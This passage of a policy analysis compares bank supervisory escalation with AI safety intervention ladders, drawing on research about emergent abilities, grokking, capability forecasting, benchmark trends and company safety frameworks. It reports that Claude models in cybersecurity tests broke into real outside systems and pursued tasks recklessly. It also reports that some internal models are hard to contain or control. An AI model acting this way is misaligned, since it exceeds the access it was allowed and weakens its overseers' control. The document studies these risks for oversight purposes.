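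Regulators could also escalate any finding that a bank leaves uncorrected for too long, but this would catch many banks that are in no danger. About 28% of the 6,775 findings the OCC issued between January 2018 and May 2023, or roughly 1,900, stayed open for more than two years (GAO). Under the new OCC and FDIC rule, by contrast, failure to correct a finding is no longer enough by itself to count as an unsafe practice.

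GAO describes one case in which the OCC used an escalation ladder of this kind. Examiners criticized a community bank's risk controls in an annual report. About three months later they began examining its financial technology business, which led to an informal enforcement action and a demand for a plan. The bank did not carry out the plan and kept expanding the business, so the OCC moved to a formal action after the next annual report. GAO calls this response timely, and it was timely for a weakness that developed slowly. At SVB, the same sequence would have had to begin by about spring 2022 to reach a formal action before the run.

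## Sudden capability gains in AI training experiments

The noncapital triggers proposed for banks work only if a weakness shows up before it does damage and the regulator is looking in the right place. An AI ladder also depends on abilities showing up before they do damage. If abilities grow gradually as developers enlarge a model or train it for longer, a well-timed test will catch them early.

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its average error, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers add data, computation and parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). Scores on particular skills often change much less smoothly.

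### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, and calls them emergent. In one test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then did far better than chance. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. Nobody could have predicted either jump by extrapolating from the smaller models' near-zero scores.

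Experts have also misjudged why models fail to improve on a test as they grow. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the changes they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the scoring rule, as in the earlier example of the 20-digit sums. If a model gets each of an answer's *L* tokens right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability

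*p*<sup>*L*</sup>.

The errors are not really independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published jumps. For an answer of 20 tokens it gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The last four points of accuracy per token add more fully correct answers than the previous 15.

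To test this explanation, Schaeffer and his coauthors had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The scores jumped with model size when they gave credit only for a perfect answer, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. They also lengthened the tests, because a short test can hide a low success rate. A model that is right 1% of the time will score zero on a 50-question test more often than not. With more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

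They then found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The re-scored arithmetic is stronger evidence, because the 92% figure would mean less if most of the tests used those two rules anyway.

Wei and his coauthors had noticed part of the problem themselves. On six tasks, small models' loss improved while their scores stayed near zero. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit explained all the jumps, since jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only has to pick one option.

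Later studies support that doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scores models saved at intermediate points in training by the probability they assign to the correct choice, which can rise gradually. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, that probability improved only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain level. Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), that jumps on MMLU and a test of common sense still appeared under a continuous score. The scoring rule therefore explains many of the jumps, but not all of them.

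### When harm requires every step to succeed

A more lenient scoring rule makes progress easier to see, but it does not make the harm gradual. If breaking into a company's network takes 20 steps and a single mistake ends the attempt, the chance of a break-in follows the last column of the table and rises suddenly. Snell and colleagues similarly point out that the measure policymakers care about may itself be all-or-nothing.

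The score for complete attempts can also understate the danger, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. At 80% accuracy per step, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 69%. At 95%, the model makes one mistake per attempt on average, and a skilled accomplice might correct it.

Partial credit gives earlier warning. Suppose accuracy per step starts at 80% and rises by one point a month, and the developer needs six months to build safeguards. The model will complete more than half of its attempts after 17 months. A trigger set at 30% complete success fires after about 14 months, which leaves only three months to build the safeguards. A trigger set at 85% accuracy per step fires after five months and leaves twelve, although the model then completes only 4% of its attempts.

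### Grokking: memorizing first, generalizing much later

An ability can also appear late in a single training run, without any change in the model's size. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small model of about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. In arithmetic modulo 97, for example, 0 comes after 96. The model saw each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could not draw on ordinary arithmetic. The researchers trained it on half of all possible division problems and tested it on the other half.

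The model got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps (a step is one update of its parameters). On problems it had not seen, it did barely better than guessing until about step 100,000 and approached a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. It memorized the training answers first and learned the general rule much later. The researchers called this delayed generalization grokking.

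The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a related task, when the model trained on 25% to 30% of the problems, removing another 1% of them lengthened the typical wait by 40% to 50%. With much more data, the two scores rose more or less together.

An overseer who tested this model on new problems at step 50,000 would have concluded that it was learning nothing useful. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined whether anything inside such a model was changing while it still did poorly on new problems. They trained an even simpler model on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible problems, and worked out how the finished model did the addition. It placed the numbers around a circle and added them by rotation, as one adds hours on a clock face, using five particular frequencies.

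This let them build two measures of hidden progress. One keeps only the five frequencies in the model's output and checks how well it does with those alone. The other removes the five frequencies and checks how much worse the model does on problems it has trained on. Together the measures divide the training into three phases, counted in epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Epochs | Inside the model | Performance on new problems |
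|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training problems | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually forms | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers fade | Improves suddenly |

The general method was therefore developing for 8,000 epochs before it appeared in the test results. A trigger based on either measure could have fired in the middle of that period.

But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to watch only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained model. They acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task and cannot predict when the jump will come. An overseer watching a new ability form for the first time would not know what to measure or when to expect the jump.

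### Identical training, different results

Researchers usually train one model at each size and draw a line through the results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small models at each size on an addition task. These models differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

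At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models doing well and others failing almost completely. As the models grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually. But a researcher who trained only one model per size could easily see a jump, because one model might fail and the next size up might succeed. The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, so the scoring rule did not create them.

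They found a similar split in real language models. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset the final layers 80 times, and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, some stayed near zero while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all scored around 25% or better. The larger model reached that level consistently at 10%.

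The exam has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The copies that scored near zero had not learned to answer in the required format. Much of this jump therefore came from learning how to take the exam, a far simpler skill than anything an AI safety threshold would cover.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when skills appear during training. They used Pythia, a family of openly published models with saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. The tasks included repeating a sequence and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

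The same skill appeared at very different points in training depending on the seed, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded on the sequence task. In an individual model, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump took less than 1% of the training.

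The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use in a prediction. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the patterns were what it had been missing. But they seem to have formed at about the same time as the ability, so they may offer little early warning. The researchers tested each skill mainly on a single example, though they report that larger sets gave similar results.

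These experiments found the most variation between training runs in skills that models are only just becoming able to learn. Safety thresholds concern such skills, so chance can still matter at the frontier even though larger models vary less on any given skill. Suppose 30% of training runs at some size would produce a dangerous skill. A developer would need nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it trains one model and doesn't find the skill, it has learned little about whether the next model of the same size will have it.

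### Abrupt gains in reinforcement learning

After learning from text, many models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested in *RL Grokking Recipe* whether this can teach a model something it could not do at all. They turned an old computer game about sorting colored robots into a programming language that no model had seen. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

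Rewarding only complete solutions achieved nothing because the model never produced one. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, while the share of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. The researchers went back to an intermediate point in this training and continued from there, rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it ended up solving nearly all of them. The researchers report similar jumps in models of other sizes and families.

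The curve steepens partly because each gain in the success rate gives the model more successes to learn from. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each. If all puzzles are equally hard, a model that succeeds on 0.01% of attempts produces a complete solution in fewer than one step in ten. At a 1% success rate, about seven of the 48 puzzles have at least one successful attempt, and at 10% about 39 do.

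*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such plateaus. Under its assumptions, when the next level of tasks is much harder than the last, the model earns almost no reward for a long period and then masters the tasks rapidly. If this holds in practice, developers can partly control how sudden the gains are through their choice of training tasks.

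In the puzzle experiment, a partial-credit trigger would have fired hundreds of steps before the jump, but the overseer could not have used it to predict when the jump would come, or even whether it would. When the researchers kept training on partial credit alone, the model never learned to solve the puzzles.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Forecasts of a model's scores on particular tasks have been much less reliable than forecasts of its loss, according to the review of earlier work in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Scores are hardest to forecast on tasks where every existing model still does no better than guessing.

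Snell and colleagues found a way to get information out of such models. They finetuned them, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. Finetuned models began to succeed at a higher loss, which is to say while they were still weaker overall, and more examples moved that point further. The researchers described the shift with the formula

*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)<sup>*α*</sup> + *C*,

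where *D* is the number of finetuning examples, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the ability should appear without finetuning.

The researchers tried this on four standard tests, using models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The predictions fell within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true value. In the best cases, they could predict an ability from models trained with a quarter of the computation it would eventually need. A developer that quadrupled its training computation every year would then get about a year's notice. However, larger models had already passed all four tests, so the researchers knew there was a jump to find, whereas a developer looking for a new danger would not.

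In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, would appear within a single training run. Researchers already knew that an attention head that looks at the previous token forms before induction appears. Howe trained 30 tiny two-layer models on an artificial language and used the formation of that head as an alarm.

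The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training. Howe used half of the models to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared inside the window in all 15 of the other models. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

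Howe also tried to trigger false alarms by training ten models that could not learn induction, in a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The simple alarm went off in all ten, but an alarm that also required early signs of induction went off in none.

Across all the tests, the best version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 runs where the ability could not appear. That sample is small, so the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. As with banks, even a low rate would matter to a developer that monitored hundreds of possible abilities, most of which never appeared.

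The forecast of a fixed 975-step gap between the alarm and the ability did not hold when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, more than doubled the gap. The ratio between the two steps was steadier, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. For an alarm at step 10,000, the forecast would be about step 11,900, with a range from 11,100 to 13,600. In a further test, the ability appeared within this range, scaled to the alarm step, in all five runs.

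A more general signal could be used without knowing how an ability works. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracks how many dimensions a model uses to represent data internally. During training, this number collapses and then recovers. The measure gave advance warning that models would learn each of the hard tasks tested, but gave none for the easy tasks, which models learned during the collapse. Whether a task is hard depends on the model, so an overseer would have to know whether a dangerous ability was hard for that model before relying on the signal.

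### How much warning a ladder could expect

The main experiments differ in what changed abruptly and in whether anything useful changed more slowly. The last column uses the three kinds of suddenness described for banks.

| Experiment | Changed abruptly | Changed gradually | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Share of perfect answers | Number of wrong tokens | Sudden change in measurement |
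| Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | Performance on new problems | The method forming inside the model | Sudden change in condition, after a hidden build-up |
| 40-digit addition (Zhao and colleagues) | Results from one model size to the next | Share of runs that succeed | Sudden change in condition |
| Pythia skills (Baherwani and colleagues) | Probability of the right answer | No early signal found | Sudden change in condition |
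| Robot puzzles (Sun and colleagues) | Share of puzzles solved | Partial credit, until it stalled | Sudden change in condition |

None of these experiments directly tests the third kind, in which an outside event triggers a weakness that has built up slowly. The finetuning results come closest. If a few hundred examples can bring out an ability that a model does not yet show, an outsider with a copy of its weights could bring out a dangerous ability that the developer's ordinary test had missed. Testing a finetuned copy as well would reduce that risk and give earlier warning of what the next model may be able to do.

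An intervention ladder needs enough days of warning to act. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and the proportions found in small models carry over to it, which nobody has shown. A jump like those in the Pythia models would take less than a day. Howe's alarm would come about two weeks before an ability that appeared on the last day, and less than five days before one that appeared on day 30. Neither warning would leave enough time to build security controls that take six months.

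But unlike a regulator, who cannot stop depositors from wanting their money, a developer can stop a training run. Two weeks is ample time to pause the run and test the latest checkpoint properly. An internal trigger could therefore be valuable even if it gives short notice, as long as the first response is to pause. Without such a signal, testing checkpoints gives only limited assurance about the final model, because an ability can appear after a little more training (*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally).

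Partial-credit triggers are easier to build because they need only a test with steps that can be scored separately. They will also fire for some models that never become dangerous. A model might pass most of the test cases in a hacking exercise for years without completing an exercise. If each alarm forces a product delay, the developer has a reason to choose a less sensitive measure.

Internal measures face a bigger obstacle. Howe could build an alarm for induction because researchers had studied it for years, and he could train dozens of models to check the alarm. Nobody has identified a comparable early sign for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A developer also cannot train 30 copies of its largest model to calibrate an alarm, let alone more copies that are unable to learn the ability.

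It is also unclear whether dangerous abilities would appear as abruptly in large models as simple ones do in small models. Most of these experiments track one narrow skill in a model with fewer than 5 billion parameters, whereas hacking into a network requires many skills. If a model learns those skills at different times and each one helps a little, its overall ability could rise gradually even if each skill appears suddenly. But if an attack only works with all of them, the model could become dangerous suddenly when it learns the last one.

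## Frontier AI models in 2025 and 2026: how much changed between tests

Testers can see how abruptly large models improve by comparing each new frontier model with the one before it. The designer of an intervention ladder needs to know how much ability increases between tests. If the increase is larger than the gap between two rungs, a model can skip a rung even if its ability grew smoothly.

### The length of task a model can complete

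The nonprofit METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, so a model with a five-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours.

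Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If the doubling time is *T* days, a gap of *t* days between tests multiplies the horizon by 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>:

| Time between tests | Slow (158 days) | Central (129 days) | Fast (104 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
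| 6 months | 2.2 times | 2.7 times | 3.4 times |
| 12 months | 5 times | 7 times | 11 times |

Suppose a developer sets its rungs at horizons of 4, 16 and 64 hours. Moving from one rung to the next then takes two doublings, or about eight and a half months. If the developer tests every three months and safeguards take six months to build, the response can take nine months, slightly longer than the time between rungs.

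The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better known than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow that much in about five months, so a developer could be wrong by five months about when a model crossed a fixed threshold. The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

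Equal multiples of task length can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a ladder's rungs are set at equal multiples of task length, they could be unevenly spaced in ability.

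One of the largest departures from the trend came in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve. A doubling time of 129 days would have predicted seven and a half hours for Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the trend's prediction. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that the newest models could do nearly all of them.

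In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By October it had not published horizons for several newer models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (Metavert). Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check for cheating. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

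### A combined score for general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids some of these limits by combining many tests. It uses results from models that took several of the same tests to estimate how hard each test is and how able each model is, so it can still rank models after they have mastered one of the tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The data site Globaia lists the top score as 122 in March 2023 (GPT-4) and 174 in November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2).

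Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both measures rely on tasks with easily checked answers, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

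A trend of 15 points a year does not mean 1.25 points every month, because the record moves only when a company releases a better model. Epoch AI gives scores for the early reasoning models, from which one can compare each gain with the 14 points a year it fitted to the period since September 2024:

| New record | Days since the last one | Gain | Gain expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 96 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
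| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 104 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| o3, April 2025 | 16 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The largest surprise in the table is about 2.3 points, or two months of ordinary progress. The scores are uncertain by a point or more in each direction, so some of that surprise may be noise. A ladder with rungs 15 points apart could absorb surprises of this size.

The best score has recently risen faster than the earlier trend. It rose by 24 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5.2 fifteen months later, compared with about 19 at the earlier pace, a difference equal to four months of progress. Part of the extra gain came from a jump in November 2026, and the next release or two should show whether that jump was a one-off.

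### FrontierMath and the middle of the scale

Scores on a single test can suggest much faster change. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The scores passed through many intermediate values. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. A system of cooperating agents from Google DeepMind scored 48%, according to AgentWiki. On a revised version of the test, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 73.2%, its Fable 5 scored 87.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (Vellum). An overseer who tested each of these systems would have had several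 warnings before scores approached 100%.

A test with a ceiling exaggerates speed in the middle of its range. At 5%, most problems are far beyond the model, so a small improvement brings few of them within reach. Around 50%, many problems are only just too hard, and the same improvement solves a lot of them. Near 100% few are left to solve. A common model of this makes the score

*s* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*d* − *a*</sup>),

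where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the test. If ability rises steadily, the score rises at a rate proportional to *s*(1 − *s*). That is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 5%, so steady progress looks five times as fast in the middle as it did near the start.

The effect disappears if we measure progress by the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one not solved. Under this model, steady progress multiplies the odds by the same factor every month.

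| Period | Score | Points gained per month | Monthly growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2025 | 5% to 13% | 2.7 | 1.4 times |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 13% to 38% | 5 | 1.3 times |
| March to September 2026 | 38% to 97.6% | 10 | 2 times |

Between the first two periods, the monthly gain in points nearly doubled, but the growth in odds did not increase. The last period looks faster by either measure, but its row is the least reliable because it mixes the original test with the revised one, and because a single problem can change the odds greatly near the ceiling. The published percentages fit a revised set of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40. If it had missed one more, its odds would have been about half as high.

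These scores also come from different setups. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% on its own, almost 30 points below the company's agent system. A developer that tests only the bare model could miss a change of that size, which depends on the software around the model.

Efficiency measures have no such ceiling. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the doubling was regular, models went from half the efficiency of the best expert attempts to matching it in about three months, and they matched it less than four months before Opus 5.5. An intervention ladder with one rung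 at "as good as the best expert" and the next at "twice as good" would have had about three months between the two.

Fast progress on tests may overstate what models do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from the benchmarks predicts tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models handled at an 80% success rate in the company's own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. At a doubling time of 129 days, a factor of 33 is a lag of about 21 months. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

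This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of automated research, but a weaker reason to worry less about computer attacks. Research is messy and its results are slow to judge, whereas an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, which makes attacks more like the tasks METR scores automatically.

### Claude Mythos: a jump or a steeper slope?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are the leading candidate for a real discontinuity, above all in cybersecurity. They arrived in April 2026, during a dispute about whether progress at Anthropic has sped up.

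METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. It fitted straight lines to the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch's index, which adds many internal tests. The scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 a year afterward, or 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Globaia). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It attributes roughly 80% of the current speedup to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause.

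The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It also covers one company, and outsiders cannot check most of it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

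A single large step at Mythos could produce some of the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit one step with the same pace before and after it. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out, and they raised the estimated speedup from Anthropic's published 1.7 to METR's 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The redrawing is informal, but it shows that the data are consistent with a jump combined with a faster pace afterward.

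A one-time jump and a lasting increase in pace affect an intervention ladder differently. If the rungs are 15 points apart and progress is 15 points a year, each rung lasts twelve months. A one-time jump of 7.5 points shortens the current rung to six months and leaves later rungs at twelve, while doubling the pace shortens every rung to six months. An overseer who has seen only the first short rung cannot tell which has happened. A wider safety margin would be enough to absorb the jump, but a lasting increase in pace calls for faster responses.

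METR's time horizons show no jump at Mythos. The longest horizon had reached about 17 hours by April 7, 2026 (Globaia). That figure is probably for Mythos Preview, which METR added in May together with its warning about the 16-hour limit. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours two months earlier, and at the usual doubling time that would have grown to 16.6 hours, almost exactly the Mythos figure. This is weak evidence against a jump, because a test with a 16-hour limit could not have measured a large one.

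The visible effects in cybersecurity were more abrupt. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos appeared. One would expect a jump in ability to cause such a spike, but a steady rise in accuracy on each step could too, as with the 20-step break-in. A release also gives many people the same ability on the same day.

Cybersecurity scores are also hard to interpret because they depend on how much computation evaluators let a model use on a task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising this limit changed the measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks the models could solve, and the apparent speed of progress. Two testers can therefore disagree about whether a model broke the trend because one of them stopped it sooner. Familiar test material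 can have a similarly large effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Anthropic's account and the outside measurements both indicate faster progress since late 2025, and both METR's horizons and the index can be explained without a sudden jump at Mythos. The models most likely continued a trend that was already steepening, perhaps with a larger step than usual. Whether cyber ability jumped is less certain, because the evidence for a jump comes mainly from real-world effects and the evidence against it from tests of general ability.

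### When danger rises and ability does not

A model can also suddenly become more dangerous without learning anything new. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation and believed the models were isolated, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access.

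In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

This was a sudden trigger of an existing weakness, like the run on Silicon Valley Bank. The models already had the skill to break in and the tendency to persist, and they caused harm once they were connected to the network. Any test of ability would have given the same score before and after the mistake, so a ladder based only on capability thresholds would have treated the isolated and connected models alike.

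But the weakness was easier to fix than the bank's. A developer can check before each run whether a test environment is isolated, and can disconnect it within minutes once someone notices that it isn't.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Most public trend data describe models that companies have released. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some of these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Outside testers usually start measuring a model when it is released, so the time a company keeps it internal adds to how long outsiders take to respond.

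METR's work at Anthropic is one example of the delay, even though METR had unusually good access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. It published that view on November 5, almost four months later. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's best score would have risen by about nine points by then, more than half of what used to be a year's gain.

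Holding models back also makes progress look more sudden in the public record than it was. If a company improves a model steadily for nine months and then releases it, outsiders see nine months of gains in one day, while the company's staff could have watched the score rise from one checkpoint to the next.

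## AI company safety frameworks: test intervals, safety margins and early activation

Outsiders often start evaluating a model only at its release, so the first warning usually has to come from the developer's own tests. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set the safeguards a model needs according to its abilities. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already work as intervention ladders, although the companies wrote the rules themselves and can change them.

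### From fixed intervals to judgment

The first frameworks set test intervals in advance, as PCA does with quarterly reports. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for a full round of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of improvements made after the main training. It set the alarm to go off while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the capability threshold, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of finetuning.

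A safety margin has to be larger than the improvement a model can make between tests, because the model can cross the alarm level the day after one test and keep improving until the next.

Anthropic had trouble with both numbers. In its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that by October 2024 it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody knew how to predict such a margin with confidence. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need numerical predictions later. It then dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the test interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been building better tests.

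The current frameworks rely more on events and on each company's judgment. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model. Its policy sets no deadline for that decision.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. Google DeepMind can test more often, or move its alarm, if faster progress makes the safety margin too small. It can also reset an alarm that a model has set off if it judges the model is still far from danger.

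| Framework | What starts an evaluation | Safety margin | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months of later improvements | Sixfold effective compute | Pause training or delay release |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold growth, or three months of finetuning | Enough to last until the next test | Hold development or release, or add other precautions |
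| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | First outside release of a new frontier model, or a material gain in a later version | Enough to last until the next assessment, adjustable | No outside release until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, or a significantly riskier model | No number | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations |

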